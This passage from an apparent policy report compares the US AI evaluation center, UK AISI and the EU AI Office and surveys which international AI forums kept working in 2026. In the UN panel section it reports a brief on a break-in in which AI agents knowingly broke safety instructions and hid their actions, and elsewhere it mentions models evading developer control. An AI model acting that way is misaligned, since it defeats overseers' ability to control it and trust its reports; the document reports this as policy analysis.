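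Their data also suggest that hostile successors account for only some closures. Presidents from the founder's own party abolished 60% of the agencies that ended. Roosevelt and Truman made many of these closures, shutting down agencies of the 1930s and 1940s.

Insulating agencies from politics makes government harder for elected leaders to direct. In 1938 Harry Truman, then a senator, wanted an independent commission to regulate the country's waterways so that transport would not become a "political football". As president, he found transport policy incoherent and hard to change, and came to support a single department under his control. Lewis argues that as insulated agencies accumulate, each new president can direct less of the government that voters elected him to run.

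Greasley and Hanretty studied 723 British public bodies between 1985 and 2008 and did not find that a change of governing party made them more likely to be closed, even though a British government with a majority in Parliament can repeal a statute fairly easily. Regulators lasted longer than bodies that represented interest groups, and right-wing governments and governments with heavy debts closed more bodies. Greasley and Hanretty's explanation is that closing a trusted regulator damages a government's credibility.

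A body can survive this way but lose important responsibilities. In 2010 a new British government reportedly considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency. It kept the agency but took away its responsibility for labelling and for checking that food matched its description. After horse meat was found in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, linked the scandal to those changes.

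### The US center under Biden and Trump

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without an act of Congress. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, as the legal news site Mondaq notes, but did not close the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a mission closer to industry, but kept its work on national security. In July 2026 Transformer wrote that the institute still had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

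Its leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, but the White House removed him after four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites a Commerce official who said the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had only then realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. Appointing someone who used to work for a company the center tests can raise fair concerns about bias, but a rule against it would exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models.

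Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took the job in late April and resigned in July. The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) reported that the director of NIST would fill in as acting director. According to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. Four months later, there was still no permanent director.

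The center's access to models improved during the same period. In May it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier agreements that it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements allow tests before and after a model's release, including in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies can take part. Later that month the Commerce Department removed its web page about the agreements without explaining why.

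In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) attributes the decision to officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and says the halt was to last until the government had carried out a new executive order. The Standing is an anonymous tracker, so its account of who gave the instruction is weak evidence. The halt itself is better established, since the Associated Press reported that members of Congress were asking about it by August.

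By then the White House was also taking over some of the center's management. Around April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to run the center jointly with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November staff had been asked to report there informally.

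### The June 2026 executive order

The order that accompanied the halt in publication created a separate process for testing frontier models. Trump had backed away from signing it in May because of concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), and signed it on 2 June. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to set up the process. It has three steps:

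- The agencies design a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
- The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".
- The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, and the two sides choose some of those partners together.

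Every step that involves a company is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The order doesn't mention the US center, and it mentions the director of NIST, the center's parent body, only as someone through whom the Commerce Secretary gives advice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) still expects the agencies to draw on the center because so much of the government's technical expertise is there.

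The order gives the government an earlier look at models that could be used for serious cyberattacks, and it gives the decision to an agency that knows a great deal about them. But the threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that evades its developer's control, would not count unless it also met the cyber threshold. The 30-day period also depends on a planned release. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so the period would not have begun. A developer can, however, ask for an assessment of a model still under development.

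### The Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn, Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the US center got its third name. He also reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, which agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from unintentionally hacking others. He then announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI.

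The Super Intelligence Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names its four leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Its announced tasks don't include testing models, but do include keeping America ahead and dealing with companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

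No single office in Washington was in charge of the response to the Hugging Face break-in, a problem the force could solve. Clayton has the standing to call agencies together, and the force has direct access to the president. It is less clear where the force will get technical advice. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testers if companies hire their own auditors. The accord does not define that role, and the administration has not said how it will check that companies keep to the accord.

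### Did the center's tests shape the decision on Mythos and Fable?

The clearest test of the center's influence came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable because of concerns about their use in cyberattacks. The administration forced Anthropic to disable its new model, a step that Sy and Hudgins call unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. This was a good opportunity for the center's assessments to affect a major decision, because the center belongs to the same department and had tested the model days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities.

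Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle between people close to the president, including Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the former AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico named seven officials involved in the first White House discussions, including Cairncross and the head of export controls, but nobody from the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

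The government later softened its position, and this change also seems to have come from outside the center. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles, who had rarely dealt with AI policy, took an interest because Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Meanwhile, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms that industry would prefer.

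This is good evidence that the center had no formal role in the decision, and weaker evidence that its findings made no difference. The government's stated concern was offensive cyber capability, which the center tests for, so the center's results may have reached the decision-makers through other people. The decision-makers may also have relied on UK AISI, which had evaluated Mythos in April and shown that it could exploit security weaknesses. Because the center's assessment is not public, outsiders can't compare what it found with what the government did.

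The center also had little role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both cases show an expertise-authority gap, meaning that the people who can assess a model are not the people who decide what happens to it. Some separation is normal, because elected leaders have to weigh a model's dangers against its economic and military value. It becomes a problem when no rule requires leaders to get an assessment first or to explain why they departed from it.

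### The case for the new arrangement

The administration argues that the United States leads in AI because it has refused to burden companies with regulation. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* adds that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. If that is right, an evaluator that slows American companies could give other countries more influence over how safe AI is. On this view, the center should concentrate on threats to national security and help companies deal with them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to protect government networks and critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead.

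There are also good arguments for moving the center closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems. The Mythos and Fable episode suggests that a small office several levels below the Commerce Secretary has little influence over urgent decisions. Decision-makers might listen sooner to testers who report to the president's advisers. Some secrecy is justified too, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. And Truman's experience shows that voters hold the president responsible for agencies he may not control.

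Critics worry about political interference with the center's findings, and also about treating model safety purely as a matter of national security. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, says this approach pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside. The administration could answer some of these objections by publishing results with the dangerous details removed, as companies and UK AISI do.

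So far the new arrangement has brought the center's staff closer to the White House, but without an announced budget increase or a public role in decisions. Informal reporting is also the hardest kind of closeness to defend, because it lets White House officials influence the center's work while the acting director remains formally responsible for it. An open transfer, with a stated mission and a named head, would have most of the same advantages and make it clear whom Congress should question.

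### UK AISI under three prime ministers

Britain built its evaluator quickly. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on frontier models in April 2023, hired researchers from AI companies and universities over the summer, and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November. The government needed no legislation, and it moved quickly because ministers took a personal interest.

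Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the UK institute after winning the 2024 election. When it renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrower mission resembled the one the Trump administration gave the US center four months later. Labour ministers had talked of giving the institute a basis in law but did not do so.

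UK AISI's influence grew under Labour. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said its April 2026 evaluation of Mythos made other countries want to learn from it (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US center found. This comparison may understate the US center's work, because companies can't publish classified findings.

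Andy Burnham, also from Labour, has since succeeded Starmer. His record is too short to show much, though the institute's budget was still far larger than the US center's in November 2026. The institute has kept its main work through one change of party and two changes of prime minister, but it has not yet faced a government that opposed its purpose.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has powers that neither of the other two bodies has. The European Commission created it in January 2024, and the EU AI Act, which became law that August, made the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models. The Commission acts mainly through the office. The office can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.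 Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the EU AI Act, companies' duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them started only in August 2026. There has been little time to see whether the EU AI Office has the staff and political support to use those powers against a large American company.

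In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, would move from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The Commission's main reason was that companies needed technical standards to comply, and these were not ready.

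The delays did not apply to the main duties for general-purpose models. Although the package would have scaled back the Act, it would have given the AI Office more work, as the sole supervisor of many AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Because the rules were set by statute, the Commission had to publish a proposal, give reasons and win votes in the European Parliament and among the member states to postpone them. It could not just tell an official to stop enforcing them. The office has less protection than the rules because it is part of the Commission, which could reorganise it or replace its head without changing the Act. The Commission also enforces the law that it asked to delay.

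### How the three bodies compare

Press reports differ on how much larger the British budget is. The Associated Press gives a ratio of about eight to one, counting only the US center's yearly allocation of $10 million. Transformer gives a ratio of almost six to one, but it counts $15 million for the US center, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year, though this is not an official figure, so the reports probably differ over whether to count the loan.

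| | US center | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision | Ministerial decision | Commission decision; powers in the EU AI Act |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | Probably $80–90 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times the US center's | More than 100, across all its tasks |
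| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | Interim director appointed in September 2025 | Commission official |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it by law |
| Publication | Stopped in June 2026 | Publishes evaluations | Must protect companies' confidential information |
| Influence on decisions | No formal role | Advises ministers and other agencies | Can lead to orders and fines |

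### Why they fared differently

A legal basis explains less than Lewis's research might suggest. UK AISI has no statute but is the strongest of the three at testing models. A short statute would also have done little to prevent what happened to the US center, because a president can usually dismiss the head of a unit inside a department, stop its publications and move its staff whether or not Congress created it. Only specific protections, such as a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish, would have made those steps harder. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would put the center into law.

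In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) also points to the importance of design. He rated six ways of governing AI, including UK AISI and the EU AI Act, and suggests that the quality of an institution's design affects its ability to withstand shocks more than it affects its legitimacy. However, he made all the ratings himself and says his sample can't separate the effects of weak design from the difficulty of overseeing more capable systems.

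Money matters more, because with three times the staff, UK AISI can test more models and still have people free to advise other agencies. But a small budget doesn't explain why the US center stopped publishing or lost two directors in three months, since neither saved any money. Budgets also depend partly on political support. Sunak's government funded a large evaluator because it wanted one, and Congress has never given the US center much more than a start-up budget.

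The change of mission explains very little of what happened to the evaluators. In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" and told their evaluators to concentrate on security. The British evaluator gained influence afterwards, and the US center was still signing new agreements in May 2026. The worst damage to the US center came a year after its mission changed.

Political demand is the explanation that best fits the record. British ministers of either party had reason to want a strong evaluator. Most frontier developers are American, and testing gives Britain a way to influence them. It also gives other governments a reason to work with Britain. In Washington, a finding about a frontier model affects some of the country's most valuable companies, and in 2026 several groups in the White House were fighting over how to treat those companies. An independent assessment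 would have limited what each group could argue for.

This explanation is based on only three bodies, and only one of them has faced a government sceptical of its original purpose. It may also be too general, since the center seems to have lost one of its directors because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If the explanation is right, though, UK AISI depends on ministers staying interested in it. If they lost interest, the government could remove the institute's director or stop its publications without asking Parliament.

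## Which international forums on AI have kept working?

The US center stopped publishing its evaluations in June 2026, but a month later an international network it belongs to finished its first guide to testing AI models. A forum with several members can keep working while one of them weakens, if the others have the staff and are willing to continue. Five questions help show which AI forums have kept working. Does the forum still meet? Who has left it or refused to sign its agreements? Does it have staff and money? What has it produced? Could anyone use it in an emergency?

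### The summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their public evaluators.

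France changed the focus when it hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. Chesterman writes that many who attended saw it as more of a trade show for AI than a forum on managing it. About 60 countries, including China, signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, while the British government said the declaration was too vague about governance and didn't adequately address national security.

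India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 brought the United States back. More than 80 countries, again including China, endorsed a declaration that contained only voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the meeting that his government rejected global governance of AI. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, he also presented a programme for exporting American AI, with new financing for buyers and a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas volunteer service.

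The summits have therefore gained signatories as their declarations have become less demanding. Later hosts also invited more countries, so the weaker texts explain only part of the growth. Even so, the American signature in Delhi is poor evidence of a return to the aims of Bletchley, and counting signatures is not a good way to judge whether the summits work.

Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced in Delhi that his country will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The government had already secured the money from its existing budget (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Officials have dropped the adjectives that changed from summit to summit and call the meeting the Geneva AI Summit. ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026) links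 this to their wish to appear inclusive and neutral. Parmelin wants the summit to focus on international law. He also urged smaller countries to organise so that a few major powers do not control the rules (BOOM, *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

The summit series has two hosts lined up, so it looks safe for now. But it has no permanent staff, and a meeting held about once a year can't help in an emergency that lasts days. The summits' most durable results are other institutions. The Bletchley meeting commissioned an international scientific report, and the Seoul meeting led to the network of evaluators.

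### The network of public evaluators

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has never been a member.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The British and American evaluators had already dropped "safety" from their own names. All ten founding members were still listed in 2026, and the new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay.

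The network has continued its work under the new name. In February 2026 it published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled, which NIST, the American standards agency, also released as *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The members met again in Seoul in July and completed their first full guide, on automated tests of large language models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice. Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before choosing a benchmark, use comparable settings and scoring rules, and keep proper logs. They should also try repeatedly to get a model's best performance, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

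If British and Japanese testers reach different conclusions about the same model during a crisis, ministers need to know whether the model behaved differently or the testers used different settings. That is much easier to settle if the testers agreed on methods beforehand.

The guide is about language models, but both the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins involved agents. The network plans to give agents particular attention in later guides. Singapore's institute has written a companion piece on testing a whole system, including the model's tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should share as much as possible and hold back only details that would help attackers or spoil future tests. The US center's halt in publication is hard to reconcile with that advice.

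The network relies on its members' staff and has published no procedure for members to warn one another about a dangerous model. An evaluator in Tokyo who found something alarming would depend on personal contacts. The evaluator would probably know whom to call in London, whereas Australia did not know whom to call in September.

### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has also survived. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs it, and UK AISI provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Bengio's team also published two short updates in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

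The second full report drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU supported it, according to FoxxeLabs' *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The United States had backed the first full report but declined to back the second, which gave it somewhat less political weight. The experts, including Americans, could still do the work because a report that only reviews published research doesn't need a government's permission to discuss that country's companies.

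The report is a reference for officials preparing for an emergency and has no function during one. Its future depends on Britain continuing to provide the staff, and no treaty requires anyone to pay for another edition.

### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly set up the United Nations' own scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution, 79/325, passed without a vote, according to a list from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025).

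Six months later, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members, the United States insisted on a vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly voted 117 in favour and 2 against, the United States and Paraguay, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

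Ukraine abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. It supported the panel itself, and its objection did not concern the UN's mandate. Britain voted in favour but asked the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for handling evidence and disagreements. Both concerns are reasonable because the panel's value depends on people trusting it.

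The panel started work quickly and published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, and its members serve until February 2029. Ressa said the panel included only findings that had broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). One finding is that the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI "remain embryonic", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

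The panel makes no policy recommendations, because its co-chairs think recommendations would make its evidence look political. A briefing from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, also cites criticism in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

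On 21 September the panel published its first brief on a single subject, the Hugging Face break-in. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the argument. Researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a system with a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. In July all three were present together outside a laboratory experiment. The most obvious lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic security. The panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said the uncertainty was no reason to assume such systems would stay controllable.

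The brief came out about two months after the attack, which is fast for a UN body of 40 scientists. The panel published it unedited so that it would be ready when world leaders met in New York. But it is a review, so officials could not have used it to stop the agents.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The session was open to all 193 UN member states, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came. The United States took part despite its vote in February, but it sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

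Before the session, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments as a group ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity is a sensible priority for countries with no frontier developers and few people able to evaluate a model. The governments' ranking helps explain why the co-chairs' summary concentrates on computing power, skills and access as well as human rights. In March, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) said the Dialogue would determine whether the principles agreed in Delhi became enforceable standards. The Dialogue produced a summary of the discussion but no standards.

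Tanner and colleagues prepared their briefing for a closed meeting of experts and also summarised the meeting. Several of the experts thought the Dialogue had given poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance. Others found it abstract and pointed out that its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel's lasts three years. Governments will therefore have to decide soon whether to continue the Dialogue.

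The two scientific reports overlap, and Bengio leads both. Tanner and colleagues report that experts thought the reports were drawing other forums towards a shared list of risks. The overlap takes up researchers' time, but it means the UN panel could continue the work if Britain stopped supporting the older report. The panel would be only a partial replacement, because it covers seven broad subjects, from child safety to the environment.

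### The G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that autumn. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, introduced a questionnaire based on the code. In it, companies describe how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. The Hiroshima Process adopted an updated questionnaire in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of G7 technology ministers.

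A month later the G7 leaders met in Évian, France. They had lunch with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies, and discussed sharing information about incidents. But none of their nine declarations mentioned the Hiroshima process.

Political interest in the Hiroshima process has faded, yet the reporting continues, probably because the OECD has permanent staff to run it. This fits Debre and Dijkstra's finding that organisations with large secretariats are the most likely to survive. The Atlantic Council describes the United States pulling back from bodies like the OECD while other countries remain engaged. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so leaders may give the process even less attention.

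Companies choose whether to submit reports and what to disclose in them, and their periodic answers to a questionnaire can't provide warning of an attack under way. The OECD's classification of AI incidents may be more useful in an emergency. Governments that adopted it could describe an event in the same terms, which the US and China will also have to do to use their planned incident channel.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, took the opposite approach and wrote a treaty. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reported that the EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025.

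The Council of Europe's convention on AI takes effect about three months after five countries ratify it, at least three of them Council members. It had not reached that number by the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature. Until it takes effect, the parties cannot hold the regular conference meant to oversee it. The convention also exempts activities that protect national security and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. Even in force, it would do more to protect people from unfair decisions by public bodies than to help governments respond to a dangerous model.

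So the stronger legal instrument has had less practical effect so far than the questionnaire, though that could change if enough countries ratify it.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a new organisation at its World AI Conference in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

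The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Five more countries, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members.

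China was the first of them to ratify the agreement (Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026)). The national legislature's standing committee approved it in early November, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational. The Russian business site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but this may apply only to Russia, whose decree approving the agreement took effect that day.

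SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published soon after the signing, reported that the organisation had not yet settled its leadership or internal rules. The organisation has produced no technical work comparable to the network's guide. Some experts summarised by Tanner and colleagues dismissed it as being for show, citing its few senior signatories and lack of Western members. They also said that few African countries had joined, which seems inconsistent with the ten that had.

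The case for the organisation is stronger than its critics acknowledge. A hundred countries belonged to none of the main AI initiatives in 2024, and it offers them membership and help in building their own capacity, the need that governments ranked first in the UN consultation. It will also have a treaty, a headquarters and presumably a secretariat, which the summits and the evaluators' network lack. But new organisations are the most likely to cease to exist, and this one depends heavily on its host. The same experts noted that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The organisation's published aims mention safety but give it no role in an emergency.

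### American withdrawals and UN cuts

In January 2026 the United States said it would leave 66 international bodies. None of the forums described above was among them, nor was the OECD or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. The list did include a few bodies that do related work, such as the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cyber defences, and the Freedom Online Coalition, which has issued joint statements on AI and human rights. It also included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which many people had proposed as a model for a scientific panel on AI.

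Two earlier decisions affect AI governance more directly. In July 2025 the United States, which pays about 8% of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, announced that it would leave the agency at the end of December 2026. UNESCO wrote a recommendation on the ethics of AI that its member states adopted in 2021, and it provides some of the staff for both the UN panel and the Global Dialogue. The United States has left UNESCO twice before and returned both times. Its departure from the World Health Organization in January 2026 could also matter in an AI emergency, because a biological attack planned with the help of AI might first look like an ordinary outbreak.

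The UN is also short of money. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026, roughly 7% less than the year before, and abolished well over 2,000 posts. The United States owes more in unpaid dues than any other member. Governments were unwilling to pay for much on AI even before these cuts. Chesterman writes that when they discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new body.

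The panel and the Dialogue are exposed to these cuts because neither has a large staff of its own. The Dialogue's secretariat staff come from Guterres's office, the UN technology office, the ITU and UNESCO, according to the United Nations (2026). This made both bodies cheap to start, but a cut in any of those offices could leave them with fewer people. So far they have produced their main work on time. Their next test is the departure of Guterres, who championed both and leaves office on 31 December 2026.

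American companies have stayed closer to the UN than their government has. In July the ITU launched a commission of about 44 heads of state, agency chiefs and executives, including people from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its priority is to help the 2.2 billion people still offline, so it doesn't make up for the missing political support on safety.

### Pax Silica

While objecting to the UN's work, the United States built its own coalition, Pax Silica. The US-led group aims to protect the supply of what AI depends on, especially computer chips and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a second meeting in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24.

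In November, on the Sunday before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA (2026), the declaration calls for joint action against economic coercion and interrupted supplies, and the signatories promise to work together to stop the theft or smuggling of sensitive AI technology. It also covers ports, energy and computer networks. Anews reports that the signatories agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security, and that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

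In July the State Department invited bids for three Pax Silica projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The first part is a system for tracking shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. Several experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary still wondered what the initiative offered, since it had no public plan. They said that after the government's hold on Anthropic's Fable, many members mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

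Pax Silica does not replace safety cooperation, because nothing in the reported terms of its declaration provides for testing models, reporting incidents or assessing evidence about risk. Its measures against theft could help with safety, since a stolen model might end up with someone who removes its safeguards. Working relationships among countries that make chips and run data centres could also be useful in an emergency, but the members have not announced any plan to use them that way.

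It is harder to tell whether Pax Silica displaces safety cooperation. If it did, its members should be losing interest in the older forums, but at least seven of the ten members of the evaluators' network have joined Pax Silica and none of them has left the network. The United States more clearly gives Pax Silica priority over the UN Dialogue. Pax Silica has a fund and an under-secretary of state in charge, while the United States sent a White House adviser to the Dialogue. But the United States had already refused to sign the Paris summit declaration ten months before Pax Silica existed, so the coalition looks more like a result of the change in American priorities than a cause of it.

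The greater danger may be to cooperation with China. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Several of the experts also feared that Pax Silica and China's new organisation would together push other governments to choose a side. Brazil has signed the Chinese agreement and Argentina has joined Pax Silica. However, governments can formally belong to both, as Kazakhstan does.

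### What the working forums have in common

| Forum | Still active in December 2026? | Departures and refusals | Staff and money | Main results | Role in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Yes; Geneva in 2027 | US and UK did not sign in Paris | Host country pays | Declarations; led to other bodies | None |
| Evaluators' network | Yes; met in July | None | Members' own staff; UK coordinates | First testing guide | Informal contacts only |
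| International AI Safety Report | Yes; latest full report in February | US did not back the second report | UK AISI secretariat | Two full reports | Background evidence |
| UN scientific panel | Yes; terms end in 2029 | US and Paraguay voted against its members | Staff from several UN bodies | Preliminary report; brief on Hugging Face | Analysis afterwards |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes; one more session planned | US objects but attends | Staff from several UN bodies | Co-chairs' summary | None |
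| G7 Hiroshima process and OECD reporting | Yes, with little attention from leaders | None | OECD secretariat | Company reports; updated questionnaire | Shared incident terms, if governments adopt them |
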